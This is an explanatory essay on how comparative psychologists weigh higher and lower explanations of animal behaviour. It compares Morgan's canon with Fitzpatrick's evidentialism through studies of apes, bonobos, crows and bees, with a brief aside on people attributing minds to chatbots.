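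The same standard applies to the mind-reading hypothesis, whose successful predictions are impressive only if its failed ones count against it. One failure came in earlier experiments by Povinelli and colleagues, where chimpanzees begging for food did not prefer a person with a bucket on her shoulder to one with a bucket over her head. Karin-D'Arcy and Povinelli's results also count against the hypothesis. Halina acknowledges the worry that journals are less willing to publish negative results, which would make the hypothesis's record look better than it is.

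### Learning from one's own experience

Povinelli and Vonk described a result that would change their minds, in what psychologists call the goggles test. Adapting a suggestion by Heyes, they imagined a chimpanzee that puts a red bucket over its head and finds itself in the dark, then puts on a blue one and can still see. It has never seen anyone else wear the buckets. It then meets two people, one wearing each. If it begs only from the person in the blue bucket, it can't be relying on how bucket-wearers usually behave.

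Researchers had done something similar with infants. Some infants tried on an opaque blindfold, and others tried on a trick blindfold they could see through. When a blindfolded adult then turned towards an object, the infants who had worn the opaque one were less likely to follow her gaze. Karg and three colleagues (2015) adapted the idea for chimpanzees, and another team adapted it for ravens. Andrews thinks both species passed.

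But Andrews had argued since 2005 that passing the test would not prove mind-reading. A chimpanzee wearing an opaque bucket might learn that it cannot do things, without thinking about sight, and expect the same of another wearer. Penn and Povinelli answered that this would not be enough, because the chimpanzee would have to realise that the bucket affects everything the wearer might try to do, including responding to a beggar, and not just that it makes the wearer bump into walls.

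Other experiments, called false-belief tests, examined whether an animal expects someone to act on a belief that the animal knows to be wrong. Bugnyar (2017), in *Apes perform like infants in false-belief tasks*, notes that researchers had thought non-human animals couldn't do this. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and three colleagues showed apes films in which a man sees where an object is, and the object then moves without his knowledge. They tracked the apes' eyes when he came back to look for it. According to Duke Today (2016), the apes looked first and longest at the place where he had last seen it.

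A behaviour-reader could do the same by following the rule that people search where they were last facing an object. In 2019, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues therefore combined the false-belief test with the goggles test in *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*. Each ape first examined a new kind of barrier, which was opaque for some apes and see-through for others. The two versions looked the same from a distance. All the apes then watched a film in which an actor saw someone hide an object in a box and went behind such a barrier. The object was then moved to a second box and finally taken away. Only the apes that had found the barrier opaque looked towards the first box, as if they expected the actor to search there.

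This is stronger evidence than the 2016 result. The actor behaved the same way for both groups, so a rule about visible cues does not predict a difference between them. Andrews's alternative can still explain the difference if an ape learns that anyone behind the opaque barrier doesn't respond to what happens on the other side. The ape must also expect the actor to keep acting as if the object had not moved. An ape that expects all this is tracking something very close to a false belief.

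In *Great apes distinguish true from false beliefs in an interactive helping task*, Buttelmann, Buttelmann and colleagues (2017) tested for the same ability by examining how apes helped a person whose belief was true or false, rather than where the apes looked. As a group, the apes distinguished the two cases. Looking and helping are the sort of paired responses that Sober's method requires. If one inner state produces both, apes that look in the right place should also be more likely to help correctly.

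### Pointing for an ignorant partner

Townrow and Krupenye (2025) tested three male bonobos, Nyota, Kanzi and Teco, in *Bonobos point more for ignorant than knowledgeable social partners*. Bonobos are close relatives of chimpanzees. Each bonobo watched an experimenter hide food under one of three cups. A second experimenter sat opposite, and the bonobo received the food if he found it. In knowledge trials, this partner watched the hiding through a window in a barrier. In ignorance trials, the barrier was opaque, so he could not see where the food went. He then waited ten seconds, asking aloud where the food was. Each bonobo had 24 trials of each kind.

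The odds that a bonobo pointed to a cup were about 3.4 times higher when the partner was ignorant (95% confidence interval roughly 1.5 to 8). The bonobos also pointed sooner, and usually at the correct cup. In a further experiment, Nyota pointed more for an ignorant partner than when there was no partner, so he was not just reaching for the food. Three animals are a small sample, and Catherine Crockford, who studies wild chimpanzees, told Michigan Public (2025) only that "at least two of three" bonobos had communicated more to the ignorant partner.

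Royka and Santos (2025), in *Informing does not require attributing ignorance*, accept that the bonobos were trying to influence the partner, but not that they represented his ignorance. They imagine a prisoner who sees a stranger pass the dungeon window and points to the key outside. The prisoner need not think that the stranger doesn't know about the key, since pointing makes sense even with no idea what the stranger knows. Similarly, the bonobos might have recognised when their partner knew where the food was, and otherwise had no view about what he knew. They would still be representing knowledge, so this is a higher explanation than behaviour-reading.

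Tibor Tauzin's *Communicative mentalization is limited in nonhuman great apes* (2025) offers a lower explanation. The bonobos first had many familiarisation trials in which the partner saw the food being hidden and gave it to them whether or not they pointed. The knowledge trials were almost the same, so the bonobos may have gone on not pointing. In the ignorance trials, a bonobo that did not point got the food only a third of the time, so pointing would get it food more often. In an earlier experiment with a larger sample and no such training, Tauzin and colleagues found that apes did not adjust their pointing to what their partner knew.

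Townrow and Krupenye found no sign that the bonobos learned during the test, which counts against the idea that the ignorance trials taught them to point. But Tauzin also suggests that the bonobos had learned from years with humans that pointing brings food, and that the familiarisation trials then taught them not to point when the partner had watched. If so, they would not have needed to learn anything more during the test. Townrow and Krupenye cite the low rate of pointing in the familiarisation trials as evidence that the bonobos do not point by default, whereas Tauzin thinks it is the result of training.

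Townrow and Krupenye (2025) explain in *Reply to Royka and Santos* that one aim had been to find out whether apes can represent states such as ignorance, which may not match reality, or only states like knowledge. Royka and Santos propose testing this by having bonobos watch someone who has not seen the food hidden go straight to the right one of 50 places. This should surprise a bonobo that represents his ignorance, but not one with no view about what he knows. Having been rewarded for pointing would not give a bonobo a reason for surprise either, so the test would also bear on Tauzin's explanation.

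## What is evidentialism, and how does it differ from the canon?

Nobody yet knows whether the bonobos pointed because their partner was ignorant or because earlier trials had trained them to. Psychologists who cite Morgan's canon may draw different conclusions in such cases because they do not all mean the same rule by it. Fitzpatrick distinguishes four versions of the canon, rejects them all, and proposes a different rule that he calls evidentialism.

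### Four versions of the canon

The prohibitive canon bans explanations that mention thoughts, beliefs or other mental states, whatever the evidence for them. This reading became common when behaviourism dominated psychology. In a 1943 textbook, C. R. Griffith told experimenters to explain behaviour by the animal's situation, the behaviour itself and the machinery that makes it possible, without appealing to "a mind". Clive Wynne still defends something close to this, though he is careful not to attribute it to Morgan.

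Supporters of the ban argue that we can't observe mental processes in animals, or that we can describe them only in human terms. Fitzpatrick replies that physicists also posit things they can't observe, such as quarks, and define them by what they do. Psychologists can define mental processes in the same way. For example, they can say that a scrub jay has a kind of episodic memory if it stores and uses information about what happened, where and when. Whether jays do this is an empirical question, and dismissing the idea as anthropomorphic assumes the answer.

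Under the conservative canon, psychologists should accept the lowest explanation that fits the data unless the evidence demands a higher one. For example, Edward Wasserman and Thomas Zentall wrote in 2006 that, without clear evidence of a more complex process, the canon "obliges us to assume" that the animal did not use one, and that we must then conclude that a simpler process can account for what it learned. Carruthers's argument about metacognition is another example. Fitzpatrick calls it "armchair denialism" because Carruthers infers that the higher explanation is false from the mere possibility of a lower one.

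Fitzpatrick objects that this version of the canon requires psychologists to accept the lower explanation because their data failed to distinguish it from a higher one. The canon is usually meant to prevent people from crediting animals with too much on too little evidence, and suspending judgement is enough for that. Accepting the lower explanation makes people more likely to credit animals with too little.

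Under the restraining canon, psychologists must not accept a higher explanation while a lower one is available, but they need not accept the lower one either. Morgan sometimes used the canon to defend a lower explanation and sometimes only to urge readers to withhold judgement. In a 1998 textbook, Aubrey Manning and Marian Dawkins applied the restraining version to honeybees, saying that we should not credit them with certain capacities "before eliminating every other possibility". Fitzpatrick suspects that many psychologists who state the conservative canon actually mean the restraining one.

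Fitzpatrick thinks the demand to eliminate every other possibility is excessive, because scientists can rarely do more than show that the alternatives are less plausible. But he also objects to milder forms of the restraining canon, because they put pressure on only one side of the debate. Karin-D'Arcy defended the canon in 2005 on the grounds that it makes psychologists "dig deeper" when they design experiments. Fitzpatrick points out that psychologists once widely assumed, without sufficient evidence, that conditioning could explain all animal behaviour, so they needed to dig deeper too.

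The cautionary canon is only a warning for students. Fitzpatrick has not seen anyone state it explicitly, but he thinks it may describe how some psychologists regard Morgan's canon. A lecturer might illustrate it with Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to small, unintended movements by his questioners. Fitzpatrick doesn't object to such stories, but he complains that students rarely hear similar ones about psychologists who wrongly denied that an animal had some ability.

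### Fitzpatrick's rule

Fitzpatrick first stated the evidentialist rule in 2008 and repeated it in 2017. Under this rule, psychologists should not endorse an explanation based on one cognitive process if the available evidence gives them no reason to prefer it to an explanation based on another, "whether this be lower or higher".

Evidentialism is symmetrical because swapping the words "higher" and "lower" leaves it unchanged, while the same swap reverses Morgan's canon. Curry recounts that the philosopher Jerry Fodor made this swap in 1999. The reversed rule, "Fodor's Pop Gun", forbids us to explain an action by a lower faculty if a higher one can explain it. Fodor asked why it would not bias us just as much toward higher faculties.

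Other philosophers have rejected the canon with different arguments. Tobias Starzak argues that its defenders need both a clear ranking of mental processes and a reason to prefer explanations from one end of it. According to Mercado, the main problem is that no ranking supplies that reason, just as ranking people by their looks would not show that beautiful people are better people. Starzak thinks psychologists should prefer the explanation with more evidence behind it, which is close to Fitzpatrick's view. In 2005, Martin Montminy considered several readings of "higher" and "lower" and found none that made the canon both correct and useful for telling thinkers from non-thinkers.

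Sean Allen-Hermanson (2005) is more sympathetic to Morgan as a philosopher. In *Morgan's Canon Revisited*, he suggests that Morgan's distinction between higher and lower faculties anticipated supervenience, where one set of facts cannot change unless another does. The picture on a screen, for instance, supervenes on the pixels because it can't change unless a pixel does. But he concludes that neither the original canon nor its recent reinterpretations offer anything useful to researchers who study animal minds.

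### An undecided experiment

An experiment on New Caledonian crows by Auguste von Bayern and colleagues shows how the rules differ in practice. The crows learned to get food by pushing down a platform with their beaks. The experimenters then put the platform at the bottom of a tube, and some crows dropped stones down the tube to release the food, without having learned to do so by trial and error.

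Neilands, Jelbert and colleagues (2016), in *How Insightful Is 'Insight'?*, describe two explanations. The crows may understand force, and realise that the platform gives way under pressure and that a heavy falling object will supply it. Or they may have learned only that the platform opens when something touches it, and use the stone to make contact. Both explanations lead us to expect the crows to drop stones. If we have no other relevant evidence, the rules give these verdicts:

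| Rule | The crows understand force (higher) | The crows are trying to make contact (lower) |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitive canon | Reject | Reject, unless someone can restate it without mentioning what crows know |
| Conservative canon | Reject for now | Accept for now |
| Restraining canon | Do not accept | May accept |
| Cautionary canon | No verdict, only a warning against haste | No verdict |
| Evidentialism | Do not accept | Do not accept |

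The mild form of the restraining canon allows a higher explanation once the evidence favours it over the lower ones, so it differs from evidentialism only over the lower explanation. For example, a psychologist who writes that the crows were just trying to make contact breaks the evidentialist rule but not the restraining canon. The strict form requires psychologists to eliminate every lower explanation first, so it can also disagree with evidentialism about the higher one. If a new experiment favoured force over contact by 20 to 1, an evidentialist could endorse force, but a strict follower of the restraining canon could not, because contact would still be possible.

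### What counts as evidence?

Fitzpatrick uses "evidence" broadly to include both behaviour and the facts about an animal's brain, way of life and relatives that can justify a prior. Evidentialism therefore allows psychologists to use priors.

Suppose an animal declines difficult tests, and this behaviour is equally probable under metacognition and under some first-order process. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so the behaviour does not change the prior probability of metacognition. Suppose that prior is 0.001 for a fruit fly (an invented number) and 0.47 for a chimpanzee (from the earlier model of shared ancestry). An evidentialist can still conclude that the fly lacks metacognition, because its prior is so low, but should not draw a conclusion about the chimpanzee. Under the conservative canon, we would deny metacognition to both animals. A likelihoodist who did not think the priors were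 well founded would say only that the behaviour favours neither explanation in either case.

Fitzpatrick's evidentialist rule is therefore for deciding which hypothesis to endorse, whereas the law of likelihood is for determining which one the evidence favours. The rule doesn't specify how to measure support, so a psychologist could follow it using likelihood ratios, posterior probabilities or model selection scores. It rules out endorsing an explanation that is no better supported than its rival, but it doesn't specify how much better the support must be, so it leaves open whether a likelihood ratio of 1.1 is a good enough reason to choose one.

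The drawback of this flexibility is that two psychologists can both follow the rule and still disagree about the crows, because one thinks birds are unlikely to understand force and the other does not. But they would at least have to defend those priors with facts about birds.

### What happens when an explanation wins by default

Fitzpatrick thinks the conservative canon does practical harm, and he gives two examples. One is the biologist Karl von Frisch's discovery that honeybees communicate the location and quality of food by dancing. For a long time, lower explanations were available, such as that bees found the food by following the scent of returning foragers. Von Frisch needed decades of research to establish that the bees were communicating. Fitzpatrick suspects that von Frisch might never have discovered this if he had accepted the lowest explanation available when he started.

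It is hard to know what von Frisch would have done under a different rule, and a scientist can investigate a hypothesis without accepting it. The lower explanation was also partly right. According to *How Animals Communicate*, odours always help bees find the exact location of new food and often seem to be enough, while the dance matters mainly when the colony is in great need. The case still supports evidentialism, but for a slightly different reason from Fitzpatrick's. Bees use both scent and dance, so someone who had settled on either explanation at the start would have missed part of the answer.

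Fitzpatrick's other example is association. Psychologists long relied on it, although if Gallistel is right, the traditional models of association fail to explain even standard conditioning. Fitzpatrick blames its status as the default explanation. Researchers who proposed a higher explanation had to rule out association, but hardly anyone had to show that association could account for the results.

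This account of how an explanation can escape scrutiny is plausible, but it depends on Gallistel being right. Specialists in learning have also tested associative models intensively for decades, so the criticism applies better to psychologists who mention association as a possible explanation without saying which model they mean or whether it predicts what the animal did.

### Looking for errors

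Under evidentialism, psychologists should look for evidence that discriminates between explanations, but the view does not specify where to find it. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, suggest looking at errors, biases and other patterns in how an animal processes information. Most experiments test whether an animal can solve a problem, but many different processes can produce the same success. Those processes may still lead to different errors. Teachers use similar reasoning when they check for copying. Two students who give the same right answer may both have known it, but if they make the same odd mistake, one of them probably copied.

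Neilands and colleagues applied this approach to the crows. If a crow understands force, it should prefer heavy objects to light ones, whereas a crow that is only trying to make contact should not care about weight. The experimenters taught twelve wild-caught crows to push the platform with their beaks, then offered them blocks of the same size that weighed either 15 grams or 1 gram. Only the heavy blocks would open the platform, and they were a different colour from the light ones so the crows could tell them apart.

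Ten of the crows dropped no blocks at all, and one dropped a single light block and stopped. The twelfth dropped 34 blocks over ten trials, 12 of them heavy and 22 light. Suppose that a crow that understood force would choose a heavy block 70% of the time (an invented figure), that a crow trying to make contact would choose at random, and that each choice is independent. The likelihood ratio in favour of contact is then

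0.5³⁴ / (0.7¹² × 0.3²²) ≈ 1,300.

Perhaps the crow could not tell the blocks apart by weight, or could not resist the light ones. To check, the experimenters trained the other eleven birds to drop stones and then tested them with the blocks again. These birds chose a heavy block first in 125 of 140 trials. Crows can therefore distinguish the blocks and learn to choose the right ones, but this one had apparently started dropping them without considering weight.

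An evidentialist can now endorse the lower explanation for this crow. The result is strong evidence about one bird but much weaker evidence about the species. It also doesn't show whether the trained birds had come to understand why weight matters or had associated the heavy blocks with food.

The evidence favoured the contact explanation, even though it was not the lowest one available. A crow that drops a stone to reproduce the effect of its beak is doing something quite sophisticated. In other experiments the evidence has favoured an even lower process. Some birds can pull up a string with food on the end at the first attempt. This could be insight, but each pull also brings the food closer, which may encourage the bird to pull again. When experimenters restricted crows' view of the food, or looped the string so that the first pulls did not move the food, the crows did much worse. A bird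 that had worked out the solution in advance should have coped better.

Halina makes a related argument in *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis* (2022). Researchers commonly require that an animal's behaviour rule out associative learning before they conclude that the animal reasons about causes. Halina argues that a powerful form of association can explain success in the standard tests of causal reasoning. She concludes that researchers should drop the requirement rather than run more experiments to rule out this form too. In her view, they should consider a wider range of explanations and test for errors, biases and limits.

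In *Old ideas, new twist*, Razavi doubts that signature testing is as new as it sounds. Krupenye and Kano's false-belief experiments, for example, had already narrowed down the possible explanations in a similar way. Razavi also questions whether the method can overcome the strongest form of the problem, in which different processes could produce all the same behaviour, including the errors, so that no behavioural experiment could separate them. But few rival explanations in psychology match that closely, and the contact and force explanations did not.

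### Explanations that are neither higher nor lower

The words "higher" and "lower" suggest a ranking with humans at the top. Curry argues that the right explanation of an animal's behaviour may not fit anywhere in that ranking. Morgan used introspection to understand animals, so the first explanation that occurred to him was always a human one, and the alternatives he considered were lesser versions of it. Curry wants psychologists to consider explanations that attribute a mind to an animal without making it humanlike. For example, a dog that can smell who walked past an hour ago is not using a weaker or stronger version of human face recognition.

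Curry therefore thinks mind-reading and behaviour-reading are not the only options. An animal might represent what others see without having any concept of belief. It might also understand other animals in a way that suits its own social life and matches no human concept. He wants psychologists to study the social behaviour of octopuses for its own sake, rather than as an early stage of ours.

The restraining canon applies only when one explanation is higher than the other, so it gives no guidance when neither is higher. Evidentialism covers these cases without any change. If an explanation based on a non-human way of representing others fits the data as well as mind-reading and behaviour-reading do, psychologists should not endorse any of the three. But they may find the non-human explanation hard to state clearly enough to test, because they have to describe it in human language.

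Curry wants to keep the canon. He compares it to a Quaker gun, a harmless log that soldiers set up to look like a cannon so that the enemy will think twice. On his reading, Morgan only wanted psychologists to consider other fair explanations before they accepted the obvious one. In the 1892 and 1903 versions of the canon, the lower explanation has to be one that we can "fairly" give, which would exclude far-fetched explanations constructed just to fit the data.

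Curry gives the example of piping plovers, which lure predators away from their nests by pretending to have a broken wing. Researchers concluded that this display is not the deliberate trick it appears to be, because closer observation showed that the birds also perform it when they have no eggs or young to protect. Evidentialism would have led to the same conclusion. Curry also thinks that the canon currently recommends agnosticism about whether animals have beliefs in cognitive scientists' sense of the word. On this reading, the canon and evidentialism differ very little. Under both, psychologists should consider alternative explanations, but Curry's canon is mainly a reminder to question the explanation that comes most naturally to us, which is usually the one we would give for a human.

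### Is evidentialism too weak?

Wasserman and Zentall told psychologists to conclude that a simpler process was at work when the evidence for a more complex one was unclear. Evidentialism forbids this, so it is not trivial, even though hardly anyone would say that psychologists should endorse explanations without evidence.

Evidentialism is less helpful about what researchers should do. *Reasoning versus association in animal cognition*, the introduction to a special section of the *Journal of Comparative Psychology*, argues that general principles such as Morgan's canon will not bring progress, and recommends a careful analysis of the opposing positions. Evidentialism is also a general principle. Neilands and colleagues could have concluded from it that they needed evidence to separate force from contact, but it was up to them to think of varying the weight of the blocks.

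The rule may be too demanding in one respect. Mayo objects to the law of likelihood on the grounds that a sceptic can easily devise a rival explanation to fit the results, and the same objection applies here. If every such rival counts, psychologists could never endorse any explanation, including a lower one. Fitzpatrick avoids this by asking only which explanation is most plausible overall. But if the invented rival fits the results perfectly, only something like a low prior can make it less plausible. Evidentialism therefore seems to need priors rather than merely allow them, so it can't avoid the argument about where they should come from.

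Mercado accepts that the canon leads to unjustified verdicts about animals' minds, but says that "empiricism gives rise to deadlocked juries". In his view, experiments are usually consistent with several explanations that are about equally well supported. This describes much of the research on chimpanzees quite well. But applying the conservative canon in these cases only produces a verdict without adding any evidence for it. Under evidentialism, psychologists can report that the evidence is evenly balanced and still work on an explanation they do not yet endorse. A zoo may have to decide how to house its chimpanzees before the question is settled, and its decision should also depend on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

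Even if the canon has no good justification, psychologists might do worse without it. Karin-D'Arcy credits it with encouraging careful interpretation, protecting researchers from error and making them examine their tests more closely. Mercado replies that nobody has yet produced evidence for these benefits, but he adds that it is just as hard to tell whether the canon has helped or hindered research, and that unsound methods have sometimes led to progress. For example, the anecdotes that Darwin and Romanes relied on helped to prompt the experiments of Morgan and Thorndike.

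Evidentialism keeps much of the canon's discipline. A psychologist must still find evidence against the contact explanation before claiming that crows understand force, but now also needs evidence to claim that they don't. However, if psychologists are much more likely to overestimate animals' abilities than to underestimate them, they may need a rule that is stricter about overestimation.

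## Is a bias toward lower explanations still needed as a safeguard?

People readily attribute minds to things. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of three moving geometric shapes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost everyone described the film in human terms, with the shapes chasing or fighting each other. If people do this with shapes, they may well do it with chimpanzees, and some defenders of the canon want a rule that favours lower explanations to compensate. This defence does not depend on simplicity, and neither do two others, one that treats the lower explanation as a null hypothesis and one that appeals to the consequences of mistakes.

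### Chasing shapes and fluent chatbots

Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, review several explanations of why people anthropomorphize. One, from Justin Barrett, who studies the psychology of religion, is that evolution may have left us too ready to detect other agents. Mistaking a bush moving in the wind for a predator did our ancestors little harm, but the opposite mistake could kill them.

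Fluent text is especially likely to have this effect, because until recently only people could produce long, relevant replies on almost any subject. In the 1960s, users credited even Joseph Weizenbaum's chatbot ELIZA with understanding, though it followed simple rules. The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever observe that this impression soon wears off with ELIZA but persists with modern language models. Freire and colleagues reply that its persistence doesn't show that the impression is correct, since better performance might just strengthen the illusion. They call the illusion "linguistic pareidolia", comparing it to seeing faces in clouds, and think that knowing you are talking to a program may not be enough to prevent it.

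All this suggests that an impression of a mind is weak evidence of one. Suppose observers have the impression in 95% of cases where the mental state is present and 80% of cases where it is absent (invented figures). The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, which already accounts for people's bias toward seeing minds. A psychologist who uses this ratio and also favors the lower explanation because people are biased has corrected for the same bias twice. Weak evidence for a mind is also not evidence against one, and Freire and colleagues accept that some attributions of mental states to AI systems may be correct.

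The bias also matters less when a result does not depend on observers' impressions. For example, observers can usually agree on which tunnel a chimpanzee reached through, even though they may disagree about whether it looks sly.

### Does the canon lead to better experiments?

Karin-D'Arcy (2005), in *The Modern Role of Morgan's Canon in Comparative Psychology*, argues that we automatically explain behaviour by beliefs and desires. This habit evolved because it helps us predict other people, which it can do even when it doesn't identify the real causes of their behaviour. A driver who moves off when the light turns green may be thinking that the cross traffic has stopped, may be following a learned routine, or may have learned that other drivers honk at people who wait. An observer who relies on intuition may not consider the last two explanations.

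The canon is meant to make psychologists consider lower explanations. Karin-D'Arcy describes an experiment in which chimpanzees could beg for food from either of two people. One had her back to the chimpanzee but looked over her shoulder with her eyes open, while the other faced the chimpanzee with her eyes closed. The chimpanzees preferred to beg from the person facing them, which suggests that they were responding to the direction of her body and not to whether she could see. A psychologist who had watched chimpanzees beg from people facing them, and concluded that chimpanzees understand seeing, would have had no reason to run this test.

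Karin-D'Arcy adds that the canon restricts only the conclusions psychologists draw, so they can still investigate any hypothesis. She thinks this restraint is especially important in ape research, where experimenters have few animals, seldom repeat each other's work, and face pressure from a public that reads about the results in the press.

The begging experiment was informative because the two explanations predicted different choices. Someone who initially assumed that chimpanzees do not understand seeing would have needed the same test to check that assumption. Karin-D'Arcy concludes that the food-competition experiments cannot show which process the chimpanzees used. She does not use the canon to establish the lower explanation, and an evidentialist could reach the same conclusion.

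### Two kinds of error

Sober's objection, in a 2005 essay, was that guarding against one kind of error raises the risk of the other. If you make a smoke alarm less sensitive so that it ignores burnt toast, it is also more likely to ignore a small fire. Suppose an animal that has some capacity passes a test for it with probability 0.8, and an animal that lacks it passes with probability 0.2. A cautious psychologist might require the animal to pass two independent tests of this kind. Another might design a single better test, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. (All these numbers are invented.)

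| Requirement | Animals without the capacity that get credit for it | Animals with the capacity that do not get credit |
|---|---|---|
| Pass one ordinary test | 20% | 20% |
| Pass both of two ordinary tests | 4% | 36% |
| Pass one better test | 5% | 5% |

Requiring stronger evidence before crediting animals with a capacity mostly replaces false attributions with missed ones, whereas a better test reduces both errors. The stricter requirement makes fewer mistakes overall if few animals have the capacity, but that is an argument from base rates. Sober concluded that "the only prophylactic we need is empiricism", meaning that good evidence is a sufficient safeguard for psychologists.

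### An inflated picture of humans

Before evidence can settle a question about animal minds, however, psychologists must agree on what they are looking for. Cameron Buckner, in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* (2013), identifies a bias that affects this step. "Anthropofabulation" combines the assumption that only human-level ability counts with an exaggerated view of what humans can do.

When competing for food, chimpanzees have had some success at responding to what others see, but they have mostly failed in cooperative tasks. Some psychologists regard success in competition as a limited form of mind-reading, but Penn and Povinelli reserve the term for an ability to reason about mental states across very different situations. Yet Povinelli has conceded that people do not rely on this ability in most everyday dealings with each other. Similarly, sceptics about episodic memory in animals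 have required conscious replay of past events. But human memory is largely a reconstruction, and people sometimes sincerely remember things that never happened.

Buckner's remedy comes from the philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1739 that when humans and animals share a mental operation, we must explain it in the same way in both. In practice, this means using criteria that are fair to both, which many experiments have not done. Christophe Boesch pointed out in 2007 that psychologists had compared captive apes, tested by another species, with children tested by their own, often with a parent nearby.

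Hume's rule requires psychologists to explain the same behaviour in the same way in humans and animals, but the shared explanation can be higher or lower. J. David Smith and colleagues trained people and two rhesus monkeys to judge whether a display was dense or sparse, and let them decline difficult trials. The monkeys' pattern of responses matched the people's, and the people said they had declined when they felt unsure. Smith argued that psychologists should not explain the same pattern by metacognition in humans and association in monkeys. Karin-D'Arcy agreed, but suggested that both species might have used association and that the humans might have described it as uncertainty afterwards.

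Buckner accepts that anthropofabulation does not always lead to false conclusions. A demanding definition of mind-reading can be useful for studying what is unique to humans. But if chimpanzees fail to meet it, that does not refute a psychologist who credited them with something less. The canon does not prevent this mistake, because it applies only after someone has decided what the higher capacity is. Buckner therefore wants psychologists to use Hume's rule alongside Morgan's, and reads the canon as advice to suspend judgement when the higher and lower explanations both fit the evidence.

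### Treating the bias directly

In a 2017 paper, *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias*, Dacey proposed dealing with anthropomorphism as psychologists deal with other unconscious biases. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he regards it as a quick way of anticipating what others will do, which can go wrong when there is no mind there. One way to reduce a stereotype is to show people examples that contradict it. Dacey suggests that researchers could imagine intelligent behaviour in animals that people seldom anthropomorphise, such as insects.

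The tendency to overestimate animals' minds is not equally strong for every species. Suppose psychologists tend to overestimate the mental abilities of chimpanzees, which look like us, and underestimate those of ants, which don't. A general preference for lower explanations would then make their judgements of chimpanzees more accurate and their judgements of ants less accurate.

Whether imagining clever insects would improve psychologists' judgements is an empirical question. Some more familiar precautions also deal with bias directly. For instance, if the person scoring a video doesn't know which condition the animal was in, their expectations can't favour either explanation.

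### Is "no higher capacity" a null hypothesis?

The second defence treats the lower explanation like the null hypothesis in a statistical test. Suppose a chimpanzee chooses between an opaque tunnel and a clear one 20 times, and the experimenters decide at random which side each tunnel is on. The null hypothesis is that the type of tunnel makes no difference, so the chimpanzee chooses the opaque one with probability 0.5 each time. If this is true, the probability that it chooses the opaque tunnel at least 15 times is about 2%. This is below the conventional threshold of 5%, so the experimenters would reject the null hypothesis.

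Bausman and Halina (2018) explain in *Not Null Enough* that the experimenters can calculate such a probability because they have held constant or randomised the other things that might affect the choice. It therefore makes sense to rule those factors out before claiming that the tunnel matters.

"The chimpanzee only reads behaviour" is a claim about what causes the data, not a statistical null hypothesis. It may also predict a preference for the opaque tunnel, so rejecting the null hypothesis does not count against it. Yet Penn and Povinelli wrote in 2007 that researchers "must first falsify the null hypothesis" that animals are not using a theory of mind. Bausman and Halina call this a "pseudo-null". They find another in ecology. Stephen Hubbell's neutral theory explains how common different species are by random births, deaths, migration and the formation of new species, without assuming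 that any species is better at competing. Hubbell argued that if this theory fits the data acceptably, the burden of proof falls on those who want a more complex one. But the neutral theory, like behaviour-reading, is a claim about causes.

Dacey describes the same gap in *Evidence against Default Models in Comparative Psychology* (2018). A model of an animal's mind is often compatible with many results, so rejecting a statistical hypothesis does not refute any particular model. Researchers can therefore use a statistical null hypothesis without treating any model of the animal's mind as the default.

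Failing to reject a null hypothesis, even a genuine one, does not show that it is true. Suppose the chimpanzee prefers the opaque tunnel and chooses it 65% of the time. The probability that it does so at least 15 times out of 20 is only about 25%, so the experiment would miss the preference about three times in four. Bausman and Halina report that researchers usually accept a 5% risk of rejecting a true null hypothesis and a 20% risk, sometimes as high as 40%, of retaining a false one.

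These unequal risks may suggest that overestimating an animal is the worse mistake. Andrews and Huss answer with a dilemma about what it means to retain a null hypothesis:

- If it means only failing to reject the hypothesis, a psychologist who retains a false one has missed a truth but has not asserted anything false. This is the milder error, but it gives no grounds for saying that chimpanzees do not read minds.
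- If it means accepting the hypothesis, the psychologist has made a false claim about chimpanzees. This is as serious an error as falsely claiming that they do read minds.

This defence of the canon requires sceptics to draw the second kind of conclusion while running only the first kind of risk. Andrews and Huss show that sceptics do draw the second kind of conclusion. They quote a 2008 paper, co-written by Povinelli, which concludes that only humans evolved the ability to reinterpret the world in terms of symbols and abstract relations.

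They also doubt that there is any special reason to treat the sceptical hypothesis as the null. One textbook recommends choosing a boring outcome as the null, but people disagree about which outcome is boring. Some would be amazed if apes could read minds, while others would expect it because apes are so closely related to us.

In 2015 Mikhalevich proposed choosing the default case by case, according to the available evidence. Dacey considers this an improvement, but in *Evidence in Default* (2023) he rejects default models altogether, arguing that they distort how researchers weigh evidence. Even a well-chosen default could do this. If earlier experiments show that jays often rely on association, those experiments already raise the prior probability of an explanation by association. A psychologist who also makes association the default, and demands extra proof for rival explanations, counts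 the same experiments twice. The analogy with statistics therefore doesn't support a general preference for lower explanations.

### The cost of being wrong

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed this way of testing hypotheses, had a different reason for treating the two errors unequally. In 1933 they compared balancing the two errors to deciding how many judges must agree before a court convicts someone. They said that whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one depends on things like the punishment and the danger to the public.

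Jonathan Birch applied similar reasoning to animals in 2018. He proposed that when a policy decision is at stake, scientists should accept that a species has some mental state if and only if affirming this has better expected consequences for welfare than not affirming it. Suppose the evidence makes it 20% probable that crabs feel pain, and a kitchen must decide whether to stun them before boiling. The table rates how bad each outcome would be, using invented numbers.

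| Decision | Cost if crabs feel pain (probability 0.2) | Cost if they do not (probability 0.8) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stun the crabs | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Do not stun them | 20 | 0 | 4 |

The kitchen should stun the crabs, even though they probably do not feel pain. If the harm of boiling them unstunned were 3 instead of 20, the expected harm of not stunning them would fall to 0.6, and the kitchen should leave them unstunned. The probability that crabs feel pain is 0.2 in both cases. Changing the amount of harm changes what the kitchen should do, but it does not change the likelihood of any observation or provide new evidence about crabs.

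The consequences of a mistake can also favour acting on the lower explanation. Even if there is a 60% chance that your dog understands the danger of traffic, it makes sense to keep it on a lead near a busy road, because a lead is a minor inconvenience and a mistake could kill the dog. You would be acting as if the lower explanation were true while believing that the higher one is more probable.

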